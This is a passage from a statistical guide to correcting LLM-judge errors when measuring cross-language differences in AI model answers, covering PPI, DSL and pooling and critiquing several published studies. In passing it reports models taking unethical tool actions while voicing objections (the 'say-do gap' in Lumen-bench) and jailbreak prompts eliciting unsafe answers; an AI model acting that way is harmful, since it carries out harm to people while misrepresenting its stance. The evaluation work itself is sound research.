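| **Polish** | ±6.6 | ±5.4 | ±5.0 |
| **Polish minus English** | ±9.2 | ±6.6 | ±6.0 |

*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) rearranges the formula so that the estimate is the average human label plus the difference between the scorer's rate on the other answers and its rate on the labelled ones. This form shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that by chance the labelled sample in each language contains 3 points more support than it should. The scorer's rate will also be higher in that sample than in the other 2,000 answers, so PPI lowers the estimate. This removes about 2.7 of the 3 extra points in English but only about 2 in Polish, where the scorer misses many of the extra supporting answers.

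With the scorer's help, 200 human labels in English are as informative as about 590 human labels alone. The scorer helps least in Polish, where the team most needs help, making 200 human labels as informative as about 300.

The interval for the corrected difference, +5 ± 6.6, still includes zero. Scoring an unlimited number of further answers would only narrow it to ±5.9. At ±5, the interval would exclude zero about half the time, but reaching that width takes about 410 human labels per language with PPI and 670 without it.

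### Relying less on a poor scorer

Plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests, and the scorer catches 80% of the refusals but also flags 10% of the other answers. With the same sample sizes, human labels alone give an interval of ±3.0 points, and plain PPI gives ±4.6. The false positives make the scorer's rate vary from sample to sample for reasons unrelated to refusals.

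PPI++ adds a weight, λ, which controls how much the scorer contributes:

estimate = average human label + λ × (scorer's rate on the other answers − scorer's rate on the labelled answers)

A λ of 0 gives the human labels alone and a λ of 1 gives plain PPI. For a two-way label, the value that minimises the variance is

λ = [n / (n + m)] × J × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / [measured rate × (1 − measured rate)]

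with n scored and m labelled answers, and J for Youden's J. This is 0.79 in English, 0.67 in Polish and 0.26 for the refusals, where it brings the interval down to ±2.7. Plain PPI is more precise than human labels alone only when this best weight exceeds one half.

Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. In practice a team has to estimate the weight, usually from the same human labels, which makes the intervals too narrow when labels are scarce. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, saw this in tests that treated one language model's scores as the truth and used another model as the scorer. Fixing the weight at 1 improved coverage, so they also fixed it at 1 in their main study, which had 40 human-rated items per comparison. With 200 labels the problem should be much smaller.

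### Unequal sampling and regression

PPI as described gives every answer in a language the same chance of a human label. A team that oversamples apparent refusals needs a version that accounts for the unequal chances. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, provide one, called *design-based supervised learning* (DSL). It replaces each answer's label with a pseudo-label:

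pseudo-label = predicted label + [if a rater labelled it: (human label − predicted label) / chance of selection]

A model trained on other human-labelled answers makes the prediction from the scorer's label and features such as language and topic. If every answer is equally likely to be selected and the prediction is just the scorer's label, the average pseudo-label is the PPI estimate.

The scorer marked 1,250 of the 10,000 German answers as refusals. Raters labelled 1 in 10 of those and 1 in 70 of the rest. About 2.3% of the rest are refusals that the scorer missed, so each has a predicted label of 0.023. An answer that no rater has seen keeps that value as its pseudo-label. If a rater finds that the answer is a refusal, its pseudo-label is 0.023 + 70 × 0.977, or about 68.4. If the rater finds that it is not, its pseudo-label is about −1.6. These values make no sense as labels for single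 answers, but the average pseudo-label over all answers is an unbiased estimate of the refusal rate.

The team can then fit a linear regression with the pseudo-labels as the outcome. With language as the only predictor, it gives the corrected language difference. Adding topic as a predictor compares the languages on similar questions, and adding an interaction between language and evaluated model shows whether the difference varies between models.

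DSL is valid even if the predictions are bad, though bad predictions widen the intervals. It requires that the team know every answer's chance of selection and that none be zero. A team that has raters check only the answers marked as refusals can't use it, because the missed refusals had no chance of selection. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, ignoring the errors of a scorer with 90% accuracy produced 95% intervals that contained the true regression coefficient only 40% of the time.

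#### When the raters also err

PPI and DSL move the results towards the raters' standard, so if the German raters are stricter than the English ones, the corrected German rate will reflect that strictness.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to studies in which an adjudicator reviews some of the raters' labels. One correction uses the reviewed answers to fix the ordinary human labels, and a second uses the fixed labels to correct the scorer. The adjudicator can concentrate on answers where raters disagree but must also review some where they agree, and each answer's probability of being reviewed must again be known. In a multilingual study, bilingual raters could be the adjudicators, and their reviews would reveal any strictness shared by all the German raters.

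In experiments with simulated data and Wikipedia comments, when the ordinary labels contained useful information, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels. The method treats the adjudicator's verdict as correct, so a bilingual adjudicator who is also stricter in German would pass that bias on.

### Modelling the scorer's errors

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, instead use *maximum likelihood adjustment*, which applies maximum likelihood estimation to regressions using two models. The main model describes how the true stance depends on language and other predictors. The error model describes how the scorer's label depends on the true stance and, where necessary, on those same predictors. For an answer without a human label, the calculation includes both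 possible true labels and weights each by its probability.

The method is efficient if the error model is right. If the team leaves language out of the model, it applies the same sensitivity and specificity to English and Polish. This brings back the bias of shared calibration, reduced only by the direct evidence in the human labels. Omitting interactions can also cause bias, for instance if the scorer misses hedged support mainly in Polish responses on one topic. PPI and DSL avoid this risk because they rely on how the team drew the sample, not on an error model.

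TeBlunthuis and colleagues give a real example of errors that depend on a predictor. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, was 92% accurate on 448,000 English news comments, but it more often wrongly flagged comments that mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. In a regression on its labels, toxic comments received slightly fewer likes, but this relationship did not appear when the human labels were used.

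The team's simulations used a classifier with 73% accuracy whose errors were correlated with a predictor. The datasets had 1,000 to 10,000 texts, of which humans had labeled 100 to 400. Maximum likelihood adjustment was the only correction tested that converged on the right answer, but its estimates were much more precise than those from the human labels alone only in the large datasets. The simulations did not include PPI or DSL.

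In the simplest case, where the label is binary and each language has its own error rates, the model cannot be misspecified, and Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood and PPI++ are equally precise in large samples. The choice between them matters more when a study includes several predictors.

### How the estimators compare

Chen and colleagues also prove that plain PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large random samples, unless the scorer is perfect. They simulated datasets of 2,000 items, with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and a scorer whose sensitivity and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When both were 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

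They then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other chatbots on Chatbot Arena. Each comparison had 414 to 494 human votes, and the team used a random 10% as the labelled sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27–30 |
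| Plain PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

All of these methods had adequate coverage. Without correction, the intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot.

The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. At a win rate near 50%, the 41 to 49 votes in each labelled sample would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than any in the table. The judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, so their scores added little information. The results are good evidence for PPI++ over the other corrections, but they don't show that correcting a weak judge was better than using the human labels alone.

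### When human labels alone are the better choice

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice on a large scale. The study used 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance detection, and collected 13 million labels from 18 language models. It tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A comparison between two languages has the same form. For each hypothesis, the study checked whether the model's labels led to the same conclusion as the full set of human labels.

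Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. These figures average the false positive rate with the rate of missed or reversed differences. High accuracy did not reliably prevent these errors, as some tasks with an F1 above 0.93 still had error rates above 50%. A researcher who chose among the models and prompts could also have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

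Baumann and colleagues then tried 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available left a false-positive rate of 30% to 38%. DSL greatly reduced this rate. *Confidence-driven inference*, a relative of PPI++ that has raters label the answers the model is likely to mislabel, brought it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than analyses of the uncorrected mix of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points.

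Using human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of around 10% with 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, it gave an overall error rate of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used the models' labels, and the best available trade-off between false positives and missed differences.

Part of the increase in missed differences is unavoidable, since a method that finds differences too readily will also find many real ones. It is harder to explain why the corrections did worse than human labels alone, because in large samples a correction with the best weight should be at least as precise. Weak model labels and unstable estimates from small samples are plausible reasons. The design may also have favoured human labels, because the full human-labelled dataset defined the right answer and the human-only analysis sometimes used as much as 70% of it. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, and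 a more accurate model would make fewer errors that need correcting.

A team can estimate from a pilot how much its scorer would help. With plenty of scored answers, PPI++ removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation between human and scorer labels. That share is 78% in the English example and 48% in the Polish one, but at most about 20% for the Chatbot Arena judges. If the share is below about 20%, the team can get the same precision with a much simpler analysis by having humans label a quarter more answers.

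TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to analyse the human labels first and use a classifier only if the results are inconclusive. This saves work, but a team that tries a second method only when the first finds no significant result has two chances of a false positive. Choosing the method before looking at the language difference is safer.

### Many languages with few labels each

A study of twenty languages may be able to afford only 50 human labels in each. If the scorer is as poor in all of them as in Polish, each corrected rate will have a standard error of about 5 points. *Partial pooling* reduces this by drawing every language's estimate towards a common value, usually the average across languages:

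pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = V / (V + s²)

V is the variance of the true rates between languages, and s is the standard error of the language's own estimate. The pull depends on how much data each group has and how much the groups differ (*An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference*, 2018). *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) traces the idea to the James–Stein estimator, whose discovery showed that separate averages are never the best way to minimise the total squared error when there are three or more groups.

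Suppose the true rates vary between languages with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Then w is 6.25 / 31.25, or 0.2, and pooling cuts the typical error from 5 points to about 2.2. This improves the estimates for most languages, but if support in Polish really is 10 points above the average, the pooled estimate will put it only about 2 points above, removing most of the difference the team was looking for.

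Pooling assumes that the languages are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data, the team has no reason to expect any particular language to stand out. This assumption is hard to defend if the scorer was trained on far more text in some languages than in others, or if the team is running the study because someone suspects that the model behaves differently in Polish. Pooling within groups of similar languages helps only if the team can say in advance which languages are similar.

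Pooling the true rates across languages hides real differences between them, while pooling the corrections leaves scorer error in place. For example, if the average correction across languages is zero and w is 0.2, the Polish correction shrinks from 7.25 points to 1.45. The Polish estimate is then 29.2% instead of 35%, so Polish support again looks lower than the true English rate of 30%.

The method of Li and Ignatiadis has the same weakness. It applies PPI++ to each group, then pulls the result towards the scorer's rate for that group by an amount chosen to minimise the average error over all groups. This works well when the scorer's rates are roughly right, but for Polish it would pull a corrected 35% back towards the scorer's faulty 27.75%.

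Emmenegger and colleagues borrow information from other groups more safely. For each group, they use the labels from all the others to learn how to predict human scores from the scorer's, then correct the remaining error with the group's own labels. If the groups are dissimilar, the estimate is less precise but not biased. They applied this method to 72 comparisons, with 14,400 human ratings in total, of how language models answered election questions after learning a user's race or party. Their intervals were narrower than PPI's.

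This wouldn't help with a simple support rate, though. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that it can improve on PPI++ only if the relationship between the scorer's scores and the human ones is curved. A two-way label has only two values, so the relationship is always a straight line. A study that uses a scale from 1 to 5 could benefit.

A team can also collect more human labels for the groups that the scorer handles worst. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, did this for raters of different ages who judged how polite or offensive a text was. For politeness, their method collected an average of 12.2 labels from raters over 50 instead of 9.2, and the error for that group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points. But the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points for politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 points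 for offensiveness.

Errors in either language affect the estimated difference between them, so moving labels from one language to the other helps only modestly. In the English and Polish example, the best split of 400 labels is about 152 English and 248 Polish, which narrows the PPI interval only from ±6.6 to ±6.4.

### Matching the method to the data

| Data available | Suitable method | Main risk |
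|---|---|---|
| Random labels in each language, useful scorer | PPI++ | Intervals too narrow with a few dozen labels |
| Random labels, weak scorer | Human labels alone | Wide intervals |
| Unequal but known chances of selection, or several predictors | DSL | Fails if some answers had no chance of selection |
| Ordinary human labels, some of them adjudicated | Chew and Williams's extension of DSL | Adjudicators may apply different standards in different languages |
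| Many scored answers and a well-understood error pattern | Maximum likelihood adjustment | Bias if the error model omits language or an interaction |
| Positives and negatives collected separately in each language | Rogan–Gladen, with each language's own error rates | Very wide intervals when J is low |
| Many languages, few labels, graded scores | Emmenegger and colleagues' recalibration | No gain for two-way labels |
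| Many languages, interest in the overall pattern | Partial pooling | Hides languages that really differ |
| No human labels in one of the languages | None of these; shared calibration is a guess | Can enlarge a false difference |

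## Judging a published language difference

Every correction in the last two sections requires human labels, which readers of a published study usually don't have. But the reported rates and the authors' account of how they checked the scorer are often enough to work out whether scorer error could have produced the result.

1. Note the label's measured rate in each language and the number of answers behind it.
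2. Find out how many answers people labelled in each language, which models wrote them, and whether the authors published a confusion table per language. An appendix or the released data is a likelier place for one than the main text.
3. Calculate the *tipping point*: how unequal the scorer's errors would have to be to produce the whole difference if the true rates were equal.
4. Check whether the validation rules out errors that unequal.

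If the true rates are equal, the measured difference D is simply one language's signed error minus the other's. A reader can turn D into three more concrete figures:

- D / (1 − true rate) is the extra false-positive rate needed in the language with the higher measured rate.
- D / true rate is the loss of sensitivity needed in the other language.
- D / higher measured rate is the share of the label's uses in the higher language that would have to be wrong, if the lower measured rate is the true one.

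### Praise for China in English and Chinese

In March 2026, Lim and Röttger published a study testing whether models write differently about American and Chinese politics in the two languages. They sorted 13,374 news articles into topics, chose 60 issues, 30 about each country, and inserted them into 100 IssueBench templates. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 wrote the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled them on the six-label scale. The published refusal rates are multiples of 1/400, which is consistent with 100 answers per model, issue and language. If so, each percentage below is based on 3,000 answers.

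| DeepSeek-V3 on China-related issues | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Only pro** | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| **Mostly pro** | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| **Neutral** | 49.4% | 43.4% |
| **Mostly con** | 23.1% | 11.2% |
| **Only con** | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| **Refusal** | 0.5% | 3.7% |

The "only pro" share is 19.3 points higher in Chinese. If the true share were 10.9% in both languages, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be about 22 points higher in Chinese (19.3 / 0.891). But the true share might be different, in which case the judge's errors in English would have to account for part of the difference. The table gives the minimum error needed to explain the difference in each case.

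| True share in both languages | "Only pro" answers missed in English | False-positive rate in Chinese | Chinese "only pro" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9% | none | 22% | 64% |
| 20% | 46% | 13% | 34% |
| 30.2% | 64% | none | none |

Other figures in the same paper make the first row hard to believe. A scorer that does better than chance can't measure a rate below its own false-positive rate, so its false-positive rate in a language is at most the lowest rate it reports in that language. On US-related issues, the judge labelled only 9.2% of Qwen-3's Chinese answers "only pro". If its false-positive rate on DeepSeek's answers was no higher than that, false positives added at most about 8 of the 19 points. The English judge would have had to miss over half of the "only pro" answers to account for the rest.

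The ceiling could fail if the judge errs more on Chinese text about China than on Chinese text about the United States. It might often confuse "mostly pro" with "only pro", for example, and praise is more common in the text about China. But that confusion can't explain the result, because with the two pro labels merged, the share still rises from 16.1% to 38.0%, while the combined share of the two con labels falls from 34.1% to 14.8%. For judge error to explain these changes, the judge would have to read large numbers of neutral or critical Chinese answers as praise.

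### A small difference with a low tipping point

DeepSeek's refusal rate is 3.2 points higher in Chinese than in English. Because very few answers are refusals, a false-positive rate about 3 points higher in Chinese would be enough to produce the whole difference. An error that small could easily go unnoticed in a validation sample.

Across all four models, the judge found no refusals among 1,200 Chinese answers on humanitarian aid, US–China trade and population decline. A false-positive rate of 3.2% would have produced about 38. About 85% of the extra Chinese refusals come from three other issues: the NBA's stance on Hong Kong protesters, Chinese cyber-espionage and Chinese foreign surveillance. On those issues, the judge labelled 14% to 19% of Chinese answers and 1% to 3% of English answers as refusals.

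The two American models rarely refused on these three issues in either language, with combined rates of 1% to 2%. So the judge doesn't generally mistake Chinese text on these subjects for refusals. It would have to make that mistake with the Chinese models in particular, which is possible because a Chinese answer that only recites an official position, such as that China opposes all cyberattacks, could count as either a refusal to discuss the issue or "only pro".

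Reading a few answers would settle this quickly. About 111 of DeepSeek's 3,000 Chinese answers carry the refusal label. If the true rate were 0.5%, at least 96 of those labels, or 86%, would be wrong. A Chinese reader who checked 20 of them at random and found 15 real refusals could dismiss wrong Chinese labels as the explanation. The same check works for "only pro", where at least 64% of the Chinese labels would have to be wrong. Lim and Röttger list the models' answers in their released data, so an outside team could do this check. The team would also need to check some English answers for missed refusals.

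### What the validation rules out

Two native speakers per language each labelled 250 answers, and a third rater settled disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.772 in English and 0.761 in Chinese. Similar agreement within each language doesn't show that the two pairs applied the same standard.

The judge's macro F1 was 0.809 in English and 0.802 in Chinese. Similar F1 scores, like similar accuracies, can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose 30 of 250 answers in each language are truly "only pro". In English the judge gives that label to 20 of them and to no other answers. In Chinese it gives the label to all 30 and to 15 others. F1 for the label is 0.80 in both languages, but the measured share is 8% in English and 18% in Chinese.

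Averaging over six labels can also hide a failure on one of them. A macro F1 of 0.802 is possible with an F1 of zero on one label if the other five average 0.96. The average also gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. If refusals occur at the rate the judge assigns them, a random sample of 250 answers would contain about two in English and five in Chinese, and those few answers determine a sixth of the score. This may be why the 95% interval for the English macro F1 is so wide, from 0.669 to 0.891.

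The appendix adds macro precision and recall for each language, and scores for merged labels (0.860 in English and 0.862 in Chinese), but it doesn't include a confusion table for any label. A reader can't calculate the signed error of "only pro" or of refusals from these averages.

A confusion table for the whole sample would have helped a good deal. If the judge mislabelled a tenth of the answers with respect to "only pro", 250 answers per language would be enough to estimate the distortion of the difference to within about 5.5 points, far less than 19 points. But that estimate would be for the average model and topic. Only about 31 of the 250 answers in each language would be DeepSeek's on China-related issues, and the distortion for those could be estimated only to within about 16 points.

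### Choosing the judge on the same answers

Lim and Röttger tested six candidate judges on the 500 human-labelled answers, chose the one with the highest macro F1, and reported its score on those same answers. A score selected this way is usually too high, because the top result is partly due to luck. If the six judges had been equally good and their scores had varied independently, the highest score would have been about 0.035 too high. The actual bias is probably smaller, since all six labelled the same answers and some were clearly worse. The published intervals don't account for this bias.

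Choosing the judge by F1 is a bigger problem than the slight inflation of the score. F1 does not favour a judge whose errors are equal in both languages, and it can favour one that repeats the raters' errors. If the Chinese raters applied "only pro" too readily, a judge that did the same would score well. The choice was also close, with Mistral Medium 3 scoring 0.875 and Gemini 0.866 on merged labels.

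A team can avoid the exaggeration by choosing the judge on one half of the labelled answers and reporting its errors on the other half. Without any extra labelling, it can also publish the language difference that each candidate judge produces on the labelled answers, next to the difference in the human labels.

### Which of the findings are safe

The rise in DeepSeek's praise for China is very unlikely to be mostly scorer error, although its measured size could be off by several points. The validation does not rule out scorer error as the cause of differences of a point or two, such as the fall in Llama-3.3's "mostly con" share on China-related issues from 19.5% to 17.8% in Chinese.

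The claim that prompt language matters more than a model's country of origin is also fragile. Lim and Röttger measured both effects with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions of labels are identical and grows as they become more different. It averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models (p = 0.038). A judge that works differently in Chinese can inflate the first average but has little effect on the second, because the comparison of origins holds the language fixed. A modest inflation would be enough to account for the gap between the two averages.

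Even if the scorer is not at fault, the wording of the prompts could still explain a difference between languages. The largest language effect was on "Chinese foreign influence campaigns", which suggests covert propaganda in English. The Chinese version, 中国的对外影响力运动, is closer to "China's drive for influence abroad" and sounds much less sinister.

### A judge validated in another study

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, from August 2025, used the IssueBench judge and relied on its English-only validation. In the main comparison of five languages, models agreed or disagreed with 239 political statements, and the researchers used word lists to sort the replies. They used the judge only in a side experiment with free text, for which they published results by model, not by language. That use was reasonable, because measuring a shift between versions of one model doesn't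 require the judge's errors to be equal across languages.

Even so, the borrowed instructions differed slightly from the validated ones. The refusal label now applied to a text that "refuses to engage with the positive aspects" of a policy. A text that only argues against the policy could fit that description, so the earlier validation is little evidence of how the judge used this label.

The word lists have their own language-dependent error because they discard replies they can't classify. Before the researchers trained the models towards left- or right-wing views, the lists classified 99.4% of English replies and 95.5% of German ones. After training, they classified 96.3% of English replies and 86.5% of French ones. If 60% of the classified replies after training agreed with a statement in each language, true agreement could be anywhere from 58% to 61% in English and from 52% to 65% in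 French.

The study's main finding is that the languages hardly differ. This finding also has a tipping point, which is how unequal the errors would have to be between languages to hide a difference large enough to matter. Before training, the discarded replies could hide a difference of only a few points, so that part of the finding is fairly safe from this error. They could hide a larger difference after training.

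### Intervals that cover only sampling variation

A table in *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) gives DeepSeek's average stance score on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test in each of 32 languages, with 95% intervals. An unnamed classifier scored every answer on a scale from −10 to 10, using the confidence-weighted formula from the study of Pakistani languages.

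The average was −1.10 in English (−2.07 to −0.04) and +2.62 in Zulu (1.88 to 3.32). The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 62 statements, so they reflect uncertainty from the choice of statements but not from the classifier's errors.

A weak classifier could make enough mistakes to produce even a difference as large as 3.72 points. When the classifier is fully confident, mistaking a "disagree" for an "agree" moves that statement's score by 10 points, so 23 such mistakes in 62 statements would produce the whole difference. Twelve would be enough if the classifier mistook "strongly disagree" for "strongly agree". For the 1.07-point difference between English and Spanish, seven of the milder mistakes would be enough.

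Nadeem and colleagues report no error rates for the classifier in any language and leave human validation to future work, so these numbers remain possible. The highest averages are in Zulu, Xhosa and Tsonga, languages in which a classifier has probably seen little training text. The formula also makes agreement positive whichever way a statement leans, and the paper describes no step that reverses the sign for left-wing statements in these averages. Without that step, a high score in Zulu would mean more agreement, not the more right-wing or authoritarian position that the table's caption describes. The design supports the conclusion that the classifier's output differs between languages by more than the choice of statements explains, but not a conclusion about what the model believes or says in Zulu.

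### A record that needs no judge

Sometimes a study can count something that requires no interpretation. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models workplace tools, such as one that filters job candidates, and asked them in English, Portuguese, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi to take clearly unethical actions. Software logged every *tool call*, the structured command a model issues to use a tool. An LLM judge then decided whether each substantive call carried out the harm and whether the model objected while making it.

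The log records the calls a model made, so counts taken from it don't depend on a judge reading Hindi correctly. Under instructions to refuse unethical requests, models made calls that could change something 4.1 points more often in Hindi than in English, and 1.7 points more often in Portuguese. Under neutral instructions, the differences from English were 5.5 points in Hindi and 2.8 in Spanish, again with more such calls in the other language. All four differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the judge's labels for harmful action supported the same four.

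A logged call can be harmless, for example when a model uses a tool to report the request to the compliance department. If the true rates of harm were equal, the extra Hindi calls would have to be largely harmless. The judge classed only about 5% of substantive calls as harmless, while human labels for 83 Portuguese cases suggest about 17%, with an interval from 7% to 31%. The log is therefore strong evidence of a difference in tool use and fairly good evidence of a difference in harm. It can't show whether the model or the prompt caused the difference, because a language model translated the requests and no one systematically checked the translations.

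The reported language difference in the *say-do gap*, in which a model objects but acts anyway, is based only on the judge's labels. By those labels, the gap occurs in 16.1% of substantive calls in Mandarin and 6.5% in English, a difference of 9.6 points. All the human labels came from one Portuguese-speaking author. Bonás and colleagues published the full confusion table, which shows that 7 of the judge's 21 say-do labels in the sample were wrong. When they reweighted the human labels to match the whole study, the overall say-do share rose from 8.6% to 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. This interval is too wide to rule out a 9.6-point error even in Portuguese, and no one checked the judge's labels in Mandarin.

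Two other judges found similar overall shares on 607 cases, so the behaviour is probably real, but their agreement doesn't establish that it is more common in Mandarin. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, produced 218 of the 268 Mandarin cases under the ethical instructions, so much of the apparent language effect may come from that model.

Few stance labels come with a log of this kind. A study can still add a mechanical measure, such as a multiple-choice version of the same questions, and check whether the language difference has the same direction on both measures.

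### Checking the answers behind the finding

A validation sample spread over many languages can have too few answers in each to support any one comparison. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had people check a GPT-5.2 judge on 300 answers, 30 in each of ten languages. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the evaluators read the other non-English answers using Google Translate. Agreement was high (kappa 0.80 to 0.83).

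Surprisingly, jailbreaking prompts got unsafe answers from Grok models more often in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). Even if a check of 30 Bengali answers found no scoring errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, roughly the size of this 9.7-point difference.

Zhang and colleagues then examined another 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the model configurations that seemed least safe in English, and confirmed the judge's labels. The English answers complied in detail, while their counterparts in languages with little training text refused briefly. Because this check targeted the answers that produced the finding, it is better evidence for the English–Bengali difference than the overall kappa, although the paper doesn't break its results down by language.

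### What a study should report

- A confusion table for each language, in counts, with separate tables for the models and topics behind the main findings.
- How the team drew the labelled answers, and whether it also used them to choose the judge or its instructions.
- The signed error of the published figure in each language, and an interval for the language difference that includes uncertainty about the scorer.
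- The tipping point for each main finding.
- The share of answers in each language that the study discarded, could not classify or received in the wrong language.
- The exact version of the scorer and its instructions in every language used.
- The answers themselves, with the human and scorer labels side by side, so that readers can calculate whatever the authors left out.
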